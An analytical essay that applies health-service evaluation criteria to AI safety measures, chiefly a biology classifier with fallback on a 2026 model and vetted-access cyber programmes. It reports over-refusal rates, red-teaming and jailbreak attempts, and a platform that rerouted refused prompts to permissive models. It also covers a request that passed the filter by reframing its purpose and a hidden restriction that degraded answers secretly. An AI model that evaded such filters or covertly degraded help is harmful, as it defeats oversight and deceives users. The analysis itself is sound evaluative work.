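# Judging AI safety measures on acceptability, efficiency, access and equity as well as effectiveness

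## The five criteria and how each is measured

AI safety measures are the technical, commercial and legal steps that companies and governments take to reduce harm from AI systems. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about dangerous viruses, a rule that only vetted scientists may use a certain model, and a law that requires developers to undergo outside audits. Most arguments about such measures concern effectiveness, meaning how much harm they prevent. People who evaluate health services have long used other criteria as well, and four of these also apply to AI: efficiency (what the measure costs for the harm it prevents), acceptability (whether the people affected find it tolerable and justified), access (who can still use the system, and who gets the protection) and equity (whether protection and burdens are shared fairly).

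An invented case shows why effectiveness alone can't settle the choice. A company finds that fraudsters use its chatbot to write scam messages for about 1,000 English-language campaigns a month. It decides that every user must upload a passport, and that an employee must read every English request before the chatbot answers, which takes about a day. The rule stops 700 of the 1,000 campaigns, so someone who asked only whether it reduces harm would have to approve it. But it also requires 2,000 readers, at $7 million a month. Users hate having a stranger read their questions about divorce and debt, and the readers hate the job. People without a passport can't use the chatbot, and it no longer helps anyone who needs an answer the same day. Polish and Tagalog speakers have to upload their passports too, but nobody reads requests in those languages, so people targeted by scams in them get no protection.

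### Where the criteria come from

*To measure NHS progress* (1974), a Socialist Health Association essay on Britain's National Health Service, was an early attempt to judge a public service by several criteria at once. It proposed monitoring medical outcome, social acceptability and economic efficiency, but admitted that "we have very little idea how the monitoring ought to be done". In *Quality assessment in health* (1984), the British health analyst Robert Maxwell proposed six dimensions of a good service: access, relevance to need, effectiveness, equity, social acceptability and efficiency.

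In his 1992 follow-up, Maxwell wrote that the number of dimensions and their definitions matter far less than accepting that there are several and that policy has to trade them off (quoted in Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2019, *Defining What is Good*). Clarke and Rao, in *Developing quality indicators to assess quality of care*, object that Maxwell left out the structure and process of care, roughly what a service has to work with and what its staff do with it. Mitchell and colleagues add that no dimension reduces to another. A hospital that becomes fairer has improved, even if nobody's treatment works better. They also warn that a hospital can't maximize every dimension at once, since extra safety checks, for instance, make patients wait longer.

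A later list, common in public health, is APEASE, which stands for acceptability, practicability, effectiveness, affordability, side-effects and equity. In *Achieving behaviour change*, a guide for the British government, West, Michie and colleagues (2020) tell officials to apply it at every stage of designing a policy, from choosing whose behaviour to change to the finished programme. Three of these criteria are not in Maxwell's list. A table in *Evaluating a multi-component intervention to reduce and break up office workers' sitting*, a study of sit-stand desks, explains practicability as whether people can carry out the plan at scale with the staff and materials they have, affordability as whether anyone can find the budget, and side-effects as the chance of unintended results, good or bad.

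Most of this transfers fairly easily to AI. Relevance to need means asking, before anyone designs a measure, whether there is a harm worth preventing. Practicability is covered by looking at effectiveness in use, because a rule that nobody can carry out prevents nothing. The four other criteria largely cover a safety measure's side-effects, such as lost users or wasted money. *Definitions of the 6 Health Care Quality Domains* gives the World Health Organization's list, which has the same five criteria plus safety. But when a measure's whole purpose is safety, that sixth domain mostly means the same thing as effectiveness.

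### Effectiveness

A measure is effective to the extent that it prevents harm in real use, compared with what would have happened without it. Developers can much more easily measure the share of harmful requests that a filter or model blocks in a prepared test. Medical researchers make a similar distinction, using "efficacy" for how well a treatment works under trial conditions and "effectiveness" for how well it works in ordinary practice.

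The passport rule shows how much a measure's results in a trial can differ from its results in practice. Suppose the readers spot 95 percent of scam requests in a trial. Once the company announces the rule, the fraudsters behind 200 of 1,000 campaigns move to a rival chatbot. The readers see the other 800 and block 760, but the fraudsters behind 60 of the blocked campaigns write their messages with another tool and send them anyway. The rule therefore prevents 700 campaigns, or 70 percent, and the trial does not show the 25-point difference. The APEASE question about effectiveness likewise covers both how much of the target group the measure reaches and how large its effect is on those it reaches.

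Measuring effectiveness in use requires a comparison. A company can introduce a filter in some regions before others and count reported harm in each, or follow what blocked users do next. It also has to count false negatives, the harmful requests that the measure misses, which is hard because they went undetected. For rare catastrophes, there may be no events to count. Test results are then the best evidence available, and it seems fair to use them as long as nobody reports a block rate as if it were the number of disasters prevented.

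### Efficiency

Efficiency is the amount of harm prevented relative to what people give up to prevent it. The passport rule costs $7 million a month and stops 700 campaigns, or $10,000 per campaign. Suppose an automatic filter stops 600 for $60,000, or $100 each, and a warning banner stops two for $1,000, or $500 each. The banner has the lowest total cost but is only a fifth as efficient as the filter. For a company that already has the filter, the cost of each additional campaign stopped is more useful. Replacing the filter with human readers would stop 100 more campaigns for an extra $6.94 million, or $69,400 each. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm a scam campaign does to its victims.

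*Development of a context-sensitive physical activity intervention for persons living with HIV* defines an intervention as affordable if the budget allows everyone it is meant for to receive it. Affordability differs from efficiency, since a large company can afford a wasteful measure, while a start-up may be unable to afford an efficient one if the full cost is due at once.

Safety measures take more than money. A filter that reads every request uses computing power that could have served other users. A measure can also delay an answer by a day, or delay by a year the release of a model that might have helped somebody. Training a model to behave well can make it worse at other things, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax".

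OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with human feedback: people ranked the model's answers, and training pushed it towards the kind they preferred. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, recounts that this made the model worse on some public language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, and that mixing some of its original type of training back in greatly reduced the loss. Other researchers found that the tax depends on model size. After similar training, models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some ability, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests that gave them no worked examples, so the tax can be negative. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the results are weak evidence of how much ability the strongest systems now lose through safety training.

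Canale's own proposal is to measure the tax at a fixed level of safety. This matters for any comparison, since a developer can always get a low tax by doing very little safety training. He also suggests measuring the effort it takes to reach the safety target, and modelling it as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N stands for the size or capability of the model, B for the effort, and a and α are numbers to estimate for each kind of risk. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that safety takes up a shrinking share of it, and an α above 1 means that the share keeps growing. Reanalysing public data on a family of small open models called Pythia, Canale estimates α at 0.60 for the computing power needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10 percent. A model ten times larger would then need about four times the defensive computing power (between 2.6 and 6 times, over his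 95 percent interval). In a second experiment, on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, α came out near zero for correcting false answers and at 0.48 for correcting risky statements about the model's own dispositions, and he could not settle it for flattery. This is a preprint by one author, who makes no claim about frontier models. Its use here is that "the" alignment tax looks like several taxes at several rates.

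A narrower quantity, the safety cost, is the helpfulness a model loses on harmless requests because of its safety training. It can differ between languages.

### Acceptability

Acceptability is the one of the five criteria that people most often measure without defining. Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2017) examined 43 systematic reviews that claimed to assess it and found none that explicitly defined it, as they report in *Acceptability of healthcare interventions*. More than half inferred it from behaviour alone, usually from how many patients dropped out, and none specified the dropout rate at which a treatment would count as unacceptable. They define acceptability as the extent to which the people who deliver or receive an intervention consider it appropriate, based on what they think and feel about it before or after trying it. They divide this into seven components, which make up the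 theoretical framework of acceptability. The questions in the right-hand column below apply these components to the passport rule.

| Component | Meaning | A question about the passport rule |
|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How a person feels about taking part | Does it make users anxious or angry? |
| Burden | The effort it seems to take | How much trouble are the upload and the wait? |
| Ethicality | How well it fits the person's values | Is it right for a stranger to read private questions? |
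| Intervention coherence | Whether the person understands it and how it works | Do users know what the readers look for? |
| Opportunity costs | What the person has to give up | What do users lose by waiting a day? |
| Perceived effectiveness | Whether the person thinks it works | Do users believe that it stops scams? |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in being able to do what it demands | Can an elderly user manage the upload? |

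The people who carry out a measure are asked the same questions. The 2,000 readers may well believe the rule stops scams and still find the work degrading.

Sekhon and colleagues recommend combining what people do with what they report, which is also a good approach for AI. Patients sometimes abandon a treatment because they feel cured, so dropping out need not mean they disliked it. With AI systems, the bigger danger is probably mistaking continued use for acceptance. A user who stays may have no alternative or may have borrowed a friend's account, and a company that watches only its subscription figures would miss both.

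People can judge a measure's acceptability before it starts, while there is still time to change it, but they can report satisfaction only afterwards. Ghiglieri, McCullough and colleagues (2026), in *Application of the Theoretical Framework of Acceptability in healthcare interventions*, found 165 studies and study plans that used the framework. Researchers assessed acceptability only after the intervention in 116 of them and only before it in six. In 102, they asked only patients or service users. When researchers used only some of the framework's components, they most often left out ethicality, in 15 of 22 cases. Leaving it out would be a mistake in AI, where the loudest complaints about safety measures tend to be about privacy and censorship.

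Acceptability depends on whether the people who use the chatbot, pay for the passport rule or carry it out will tolerate the rule. They may tolerate a rule they dislike because they see the reason for it, as drivers do with speed limits. Majority support in a public poll isn't enough to show acceptability, because most of the public may never use the chatbot.

Legitimacy is also separate from acceptability. The Ethiopian Ministry of Health's *Components of healthcare quality* defines acceptability as how well care matches the wishes and expectations of patients, and legitimacy as how well it matches the preferences of society, as expressed in ethical principles, norms and laws. A parliament can make an age-check law legitimate by passing it in a proper vote, even if the teenagers and parents who live under it find it intolerable. The two overlap somewhat, because people are more willing to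 call a rule justified when they trust whoever made it.

### Access

In AI, "access" covers two things, and a measure can provide one without the other. Access to the system means that people with a legitimate use can still use it once the measure is in place, and access to protection means that the measure covers the people at risk.

The passport rule reduces access to the system but protects people whom English-language scammers would have cheated. Publishing a model's weights (its full set of parameters) does the reverse. Many more people can use the model, since anyone with suitable hardware can run it, but the filter on the company's servers no longer protects people from malicious users. A single score for access would hide the difference between access to the system and access to protection.

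Access to the system depends on more than whether the product is available in a given country. *Improving access to psychosocial interventions for common mental health problems* separates an adequate supply of services from the financial, organisational, social and cultural barriers that stop people from getting them. The chatbot in the example is available everywhere, so availability is a poor measure of access to it. A better measure would be the share of legitimate users who get through the passport check, how long it takes them, and the number of false positives, meaning harmless requests or people that the measure treats as dangerous.

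Access to protection is measured by the share of people at risk whom a safety measure covers. It is easy to confuse with effectiveness. In medicine, *Defining quality of care* (2000) distinguishes whether patients obtain care from whether the care works once they have it. Similarly, a scam filter can work very well for everyone it covers but leave out half of the people whom fraudsters target.

### Equity

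Access is about how many people can use a system, and equity is about who they are. Two identity checks might each turn away 5 percent of a chatbot's legitimate users. The first turns away 5 percent in every country, while the second turns away 1 percent in rich countries and 41 percent in poor ones, where a tenth of the users live. The checks score the same on access, and the averages alone don't show the difference in equity.

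Some evaluators do not treat equity as a separate criterion. *Developing 'robust performance benchmarks' for the next Australian Health Care Agreement* treats it as how the other results are distributed across a population. For example, a hospital may serve most of its patients very well but serve some groups, by race, gender or region, badly. Measuring equity then means reporting every other result by group. For an AI safety measure, the groups include speakers of different languages, small and large firms, rich and poor countries and, if the measure delays something or uses it up, different generations.

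Splitting the figures by group still leaves someone to decide which distribution is fair, and the health definitions disagree. *Six Domains of Healthcare Quality*, from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, defines care as equitable if its quality does not vary with personal characteristics. The APEASE test is whether an intervention widens or narrows the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people. Suppose a company pays for extra scam protection in the three languages whose speakers lose the most money to fraud. This is a gain by the APEASE test but a departure from equal treatment by AHRQ's, unless one counts how well people end up protected rather than the effort put into protecting them. Equal treatment also has a well-known weakness, since shutting everybody out achieves it. A verdict on equity should therefore state its standard and appear next to the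 access figures, because it means little without them.

### How the criteria affect each other

Sekhon and colleagues call acceptability a necessary but not sufficient condition for effectiveness. They say patients are more likely to stick to a treatment they find acceptable, and staff who find a treatment unacceptable may not deliver it as its designers intended.

Both routes exist for AI measures. If the readers who hate their job start to skim, and catch 80 percent of the scam requests they see instead of 95 percent, they block 640 of the 800. If 60 of those blocked campaigns still go ahead by other means, the rule prevents 580, which is fewer than the automatic filter prevents at less than a hundredth of the cost. Honest users who resent the passport check may also follow the fraudsters to the rival chatbot, which may have no protection. The company then sees fewer scams on its own service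 and could easily mistake that for success.

Improving on one criterion can also help with another. Mitchell and colleagues note that better clinical results can save money, for example by preventing readmissions. A more precise scam filter would likewise stop more scams while bothering fewer honest people. They also note that some definitions overlap, so that an improvement on one criterion is by definition an improvement on another. For example, perceived effectiveness is part of acceptability. This overlap is harmless in a discussion, but anyone who adds up the scores may count the same fact twice.

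### What evaluators have measured so far

In practice, the five criteria get unequal attention. AHRQ reports that the vast majority of existing health measures cover effectiveness and safety, and fewer cover efficiency and equity. Researchers who try to use a full list of criteria run into the same shortage. *A scoping review of the acceptability, feasibility and effectiveness* of routine hospital testing for blood-borne viruses, from 2026, sorts its findings by the six APEASE headings, and for one 2024 study the cells for acceptability, affordability, side-effects and equity all read "No data". An empty cell is better than a guess, but a decision-maker who wants all the criteria filled in will often have to fund new research.

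AI has had grading instruments of its own for a few years. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, wrote one for the policies in which AI companies set out how they will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Only four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had published such a policy at the time. The rubric has seven criteria in three groups, with 21 indicators to make them concrete:

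- Effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness).
- Adherence: how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely the company is to keep them (compliance), and whether the staff responsible have the power to act (empowerment).
- Assurance: whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them (transparency), and whether third parties examine them (external scrutiny).

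Graders score each criterion from A, the gold standard, to F. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to set the grades: a survey of outside researchers, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades.

The adherence group is a useful addition to the health lists because a hospital that buys a treatment normally means to use it, whereas an AI company's safety policy is a promise about its own future conduct, often against its commercial interest. But effectiveness is the only one of the five criteria that the rubric grades directly. Feasibility touches on cost and acceptability, from the company's side. None of the seven headings concerns what users lose, which people the measure excludes, or how the burden is divided between rich and poor countries. A company could write something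 like the passport rule into its framework, aim it at biological weapons instead of scams, hire the readers, follow the policy and admit auditors without obviously lowering its grades on any of the seven criteria as Alaga and colleagues define them. They acknowledge that the list is unlikely to be exhaustive, that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that the rubric weights all seven equally although they are unlikely to be equally important.

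## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a language model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, with a filter that kept it from answering most questions about biology. Anthropic wanted to stop the very few people who might use the model to make a biological weapon, but nearly everyone whose questions the filter blocks is likely to be a student, patient, doctor or scientist. Blocking them may still be worth it, since one successful attack could kill a huge number of people, but that depends on how much protection a wide filter adds over a narrow one. Anthropic has announced how many fewer requests the filter now blocks, but not how many dangerous ones it misses.

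### How the filter works

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's launch announcement said the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user saw a notice. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic can let Opus 4.8 respond because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

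Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, says that the apps switch to the fallback model automatically. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a blocked request and a stated reason, unless they set up a fallback themselves. The classifiers check more than the user's latest message. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists memory, files and search results among the possible triggers, so a harmless message can be blocked because of an attached paper.

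Anthropic trains these classifiers from a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how the developer uses the rules to generate a large amount of artificial training data and adds many harmless examples to keep false positives down. To cover something new, the developer rewrites the rules and retrains the filter.

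### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic blocked only a narrow range of weapons-related biology requests on earlier models. With Fable 5 it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. One test asked models to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus, used to deliver gene therapy, would assemble properly. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

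The evidence in the system card is mixed. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with a language-model expert and used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But the model rarely produced original ideas, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

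Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can exploit this overlap to make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore gave the filter a safety margin. The filter blocked harmful and dual-use requests, as well as many borderline ones that were very likely harmless.

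The margin also saved time. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The wide filter was therefore partly a result of launching early, and biology users bore most of the burden.

In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a product must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. In the biologist's view, Anthropic has imagined catastrophes without demonstrating them. The post, which appeared after a US export-control directive had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, adds that progress in biology depends on slow experiments that reasoning cannot replace.

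The demand for evidence is fair. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and admits that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work in reality. The point about experiments is a weaker argument against the filter, because if slow experiments limit what a weapon-maker can gain from Fable 5, they also limit what a drug researcher loses without it.

### Which requests the filter caught

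Complaints began within a day. Silicon Canals reported that The Verge and Business Insider had asked Fable 5 about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) and got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the filter went off even when the only message in a session was "Hello", possibly because it was also checking stored files or memory. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to AIChief, Fable 5 did answer The Verge's questions "what is cancer" and "what is DNA", and when it declined a question, Opus 4.8 usually answered accurately.

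*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unreviewed outside test, measured how often the filter blocks harmless questions. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent them to Fable 5 one at a time. The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

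| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall block rate of 36 percent doesn't describe ordinary use, because the tester chose five of the eight subjects for being in or near the areas that the classifiers cover. The samples are also small and not random. The tester emphasizes that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each, a gap of four could easily be chance. The difference between 15 blocks out of 15 in school biology and none out of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics is very unlikely to be chance. The test covered a single configuration of a filter that Anthropic can change at any time. It also ran through Claude Code,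 Anthropic's programming tool, where the blocks appeared as error messages and no older model answered instead. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job.

Anthropic's own figures look much better. The company said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. (Silicon Canals misquoted this as the classifiers triggering in more than 95 percent of sessions.) These figures combine all the classifiers and include sessions on every subject. If 3 sessions in 100 touched on biology and the filter caught every one, 97 percent could still have no fallback, but a biology student would never get an answer to a biology question from Fable 5.

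Other figures in the system card show how much the result depends on what Anthropic counts. Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of harmless but sensitive prompts when developers connected to it directly, and 0.49 percent on Anthropic's website. That test covers 16 policy areas and isn't specific to biology, and it presumably doesn't count a prompt as refused if Opus 4.8 answers it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, 20.9 percent of attempts triggered a fallback. Judging the biology filter requires the share of harmless biology requests that it flags, which neither the launch announcement nor the August update gives.

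### The August revision

Anthropic replaced the filter in early August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own testing. Users should now see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks.

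If the new version of the filter misses no more dangerous requests than the old one did, the drop means that at least 85 percent of the old biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests involved requests that the company now considers acceptable.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. The help page also lists drug design. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. The same applies to its September successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions 60 percent fewer false positives, but that figure applies to cybersecurity.

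Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no false-negative rate with the revision and cited no outside test. A company can reduce fallbacks by making the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or by blocking less and letting more of the dangerous ones through. Anthropic says the classifier has improved, and retraining could have done that, but the 85 percent drop in fallbacks is compatible with either explanation.

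At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to get past the cybersecurity filter with a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on most requests. None succeeded, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The launch announcement has no comparable results for the biology filter.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

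If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. In an invented example, users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. That is about 526 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught. If the false-positive rate is 0.05 percent, the filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one.

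The general formula is

R = f(1 − p) / (s · p)

where R is the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught, p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Raising s from 95 to 99 percent hardly matters, since R only falls from 526 to 505. Cutting f to a tenth cuts R to a tenth.

The filter can be worth its cost even at a ratio of 526 wrongly blocked users to one harmful request caught. Suppose each wrongly blocked user loses a dollar's worth of usefulness, so that catching one harmful request costs $526, and suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The filter is then worth its cost if it prevents at least one attack for every 19 million harmful requests it blocks.

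That average doesn't show whether the safety margin is worth having. Suppose a narrow filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, and a wide one with a rate of 0.5 percent catches 95. The wide filter stops five more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 9,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. Fable 5's margin might have a better ratio than this or a much worse one, and outsiders can't tell without false-negative rates for the wide and narrow versions.

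The fallback makes each false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. The loss in quality depends on the task. Someone who asks a basic question, such as what mitochondria do, probably loses nothing. On HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations written by physicians, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. On a set of biological data problems that human experts had failed to solve, they scored 46.1 and 40.0 percent.

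### What the filter costs to run

Filters like this used to take a lot of computing power. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system needed 23 percent more computing power and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, which limited its use.

Cunningham and colleagues first had a single classifier judge each answer together with its request. In tests with human attackers, this version had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the old pair, but it used around 50 percent more computation. They then had a lighter classifier screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to one that needs more computation. Together with other improvements, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added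 linear probes, simple formulas that reuse numbers the main model computes while writing its answer.

The finished system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. If the 23 percent figure also holds for the old pair of classifiers in this comparison, the finished system's overhead is a little under 1 percent. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. On 10 million requests that would be 5,000 flags, compared with 38,000 at the 2025 rate.

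The savings didn't come from weaker protection, at least in Anthropic's own tests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the project's systems, and none found a way to make the finished system answer all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

These rates don't apply to Fable 5, because they come from a filter for weapons-related content, and Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology filter much wider. But they suggest that the computing power a filter uses need no longer be a major drawback. The main drawback of a wide filter is that it makes the model less useful, and Anthropic controls how much less when it decides which subjects to block.

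### Where blocked users went

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report provides some evidence of effectiveness in real use. According to Business Standard, the report describes five cases in which biology work with Claude models could have supported weapons development. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it isn't a test of Fable 5's filter in particular.

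In May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through another company's platform, which automatically sent prompts that Claude rejected to other developers' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities. In another case, classifiers kept a researcher from using the more capable Claude models, so the researcher spent several weeks working with weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models provided only limited help.

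One grant application got through because it presented the research as a way of making viruses less harmful. Opus 5 prepared the entire application in about an hour. The research may have been legitimate, so this isn't clearly a false negative. But Opus 5 now also answers the biology requests Fable 5 passes on, so a user can still get a capable research assistant after a fallback. The remaining cases involved toxins with possible medical uses, and Anthropic banned both accounts.

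The relay platform switched to another model, as the fraudsters in the passport example did. When users can switch, a block on Claude prevents harm only to the extent that the other model is worse at the task, and the press account doesn't cover how well the other models did. The cases Anthropic detected also can't show how many it missed. Anthropic concludes that its classifiers can stop clearly high-risk work but need support from programmes that check who researchers are and what they are working on.

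### The visible fallback and the hidden restriction

At launch, Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Users affected by this restriction got no notice and no fallback. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original system card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

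Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic expected this restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and had hidden it because a notice would help people learn which phrasings to avoid. According to the article, the restriction drew sharper criticism than the biology filter. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the restriction "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that it would widen the gap between Anthropic and independent researchers, because Anthropic's own teams could use the model without it.

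Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. By June 11 it had revised the system card, and these requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model. *Behold Mythos!* notes that users are notified both when the system refuses a request and when it passes one on.

The hidden restriction was less acceptable than the biology filter even though it probably affected far fewer people, so the number of people a measure affects is a poor guide to its acceptability. A student who sees that Opus 4.8 has answered can rephrase the question or try another product. An AI researcher whose code kept failing would have had no way to tell whether the mistake was their own, and would have paid the full Fable 5 price for the answer. In Sekhon and colleagues' framework, the hidden restriction did badly on ethicality. It also did badly on intervention coherence, because people couldn't understand a measure they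 didn't know was affecting them.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for secrecy. A notice tells an attacker which attempts have failed, so the visible version may well be easier to get round. But secrecy prevents honest users from reporting false positives, and Anthropic relies on those reports to improve its filters. Making the restriction visible fixed this problem, but it didn't settle whether a company should decide alone which AI research to restrict.

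To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before any answer appears. It charges separately for the fallback answer from Opus. A user can therefore pay for a false positive. At launch, Anthropic also introduced a rule to keep business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and identify false positives. Companies with confidential research may mind this retention more than an occasional answer from Opus.

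### Who is still shut out

The August revision mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Professional biologists are still the main group without full access, unless they get into a vetted-access programme. By contrast, Anthropic reported at launch that its own protein-design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If outside researchers could do the same, the filter is delaying some of their work, which will also harm future patients.

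The protection is spread more evenly, because it extends to everyone an attack might have harmed, including people who have never used Claude. But it only covers attacks for which someone would have needed Anthropic's model, and it weakens as other developers release models of similar ability with fewer restrictions.

### Verdict on the biology filter

- Effectiveness: The filter probably prevents some harm, but nobody can say how much. Anthropic's classifiers have stopped risky work, some of which then moved to other models. A false-negative rate and an outside test of the revised filter are missing.
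- Efficiency: Computing costs can be very low, and the fallback limits what users lose. The launch version blocked far more than it needed to, by Anthropic's own later standard. Whether the remaining safety margin is worth its cost is unknown.
- Acceptability: The visible fallback is much easier to defend than the hidden restriction was. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and specialists who complained, and they may not be typical users.
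- Access: Access to the system is now good for everyday health and study questions, if Anthropic's tests are right, and poor for professional biology. Access to protection is broad but stops at Anthropic's own models.
- Equity: Outside biologists carry most of the burden of a measure that protects everybody, while Anthropic's own scientists can use the full model. Fallback rates by profession, country and language would show whether other groups are also losing out.

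## Restricting the strongest models to vetted users

Vetted access depends on who the user is, unlike the biology filter, which depends on what the user asks. A company checks each applicant's identity and purpose and gives the capability only to those who pass. Anthropic and OpenAI use vetted access mainly for cybersecurity, where a defender repairing a weakness sends much the same requests as a criminal exploiting it. The companies hope that defenders can repair the most important software before attackers have equally good models. But this head start may last only a few months, and the companies have so far given access to only a small share of those who need it.

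### From application to appeal

Anthropic runs two schemes. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it picks the members and gives them its strongest models for defensive work, first Claude Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5. The second scheme takes applications from anyone with a paid plan, a billing account or a linked cloud account. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, this scheme now has three tiers and includes Mythos 5.1. It previously had one tier and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Security professionals outside Glasswing can now apply for access to a Mythos model.

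OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, accepts applications from individuals and organisations. On a help page that uses the programme's older name, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI says it may ask about an applicant's security expertise, their planned defensive work and the account they will use. It then weighs identity, risk and intended use, and approval isn't automatic.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for approved users. Daybreak Blue, which suits most defenders, switches off the outside filters on general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security research and to refuse less. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Blue changes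 almost nothing on these requests because the model itself still declines. In one internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting weaknesses, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports.

Anthropic blocks some requests even from users it has vetted. Cycode, a security company that joined the verification programme, explains that vetted users can get help with dual-use work but never with ransomware or mass data theft.

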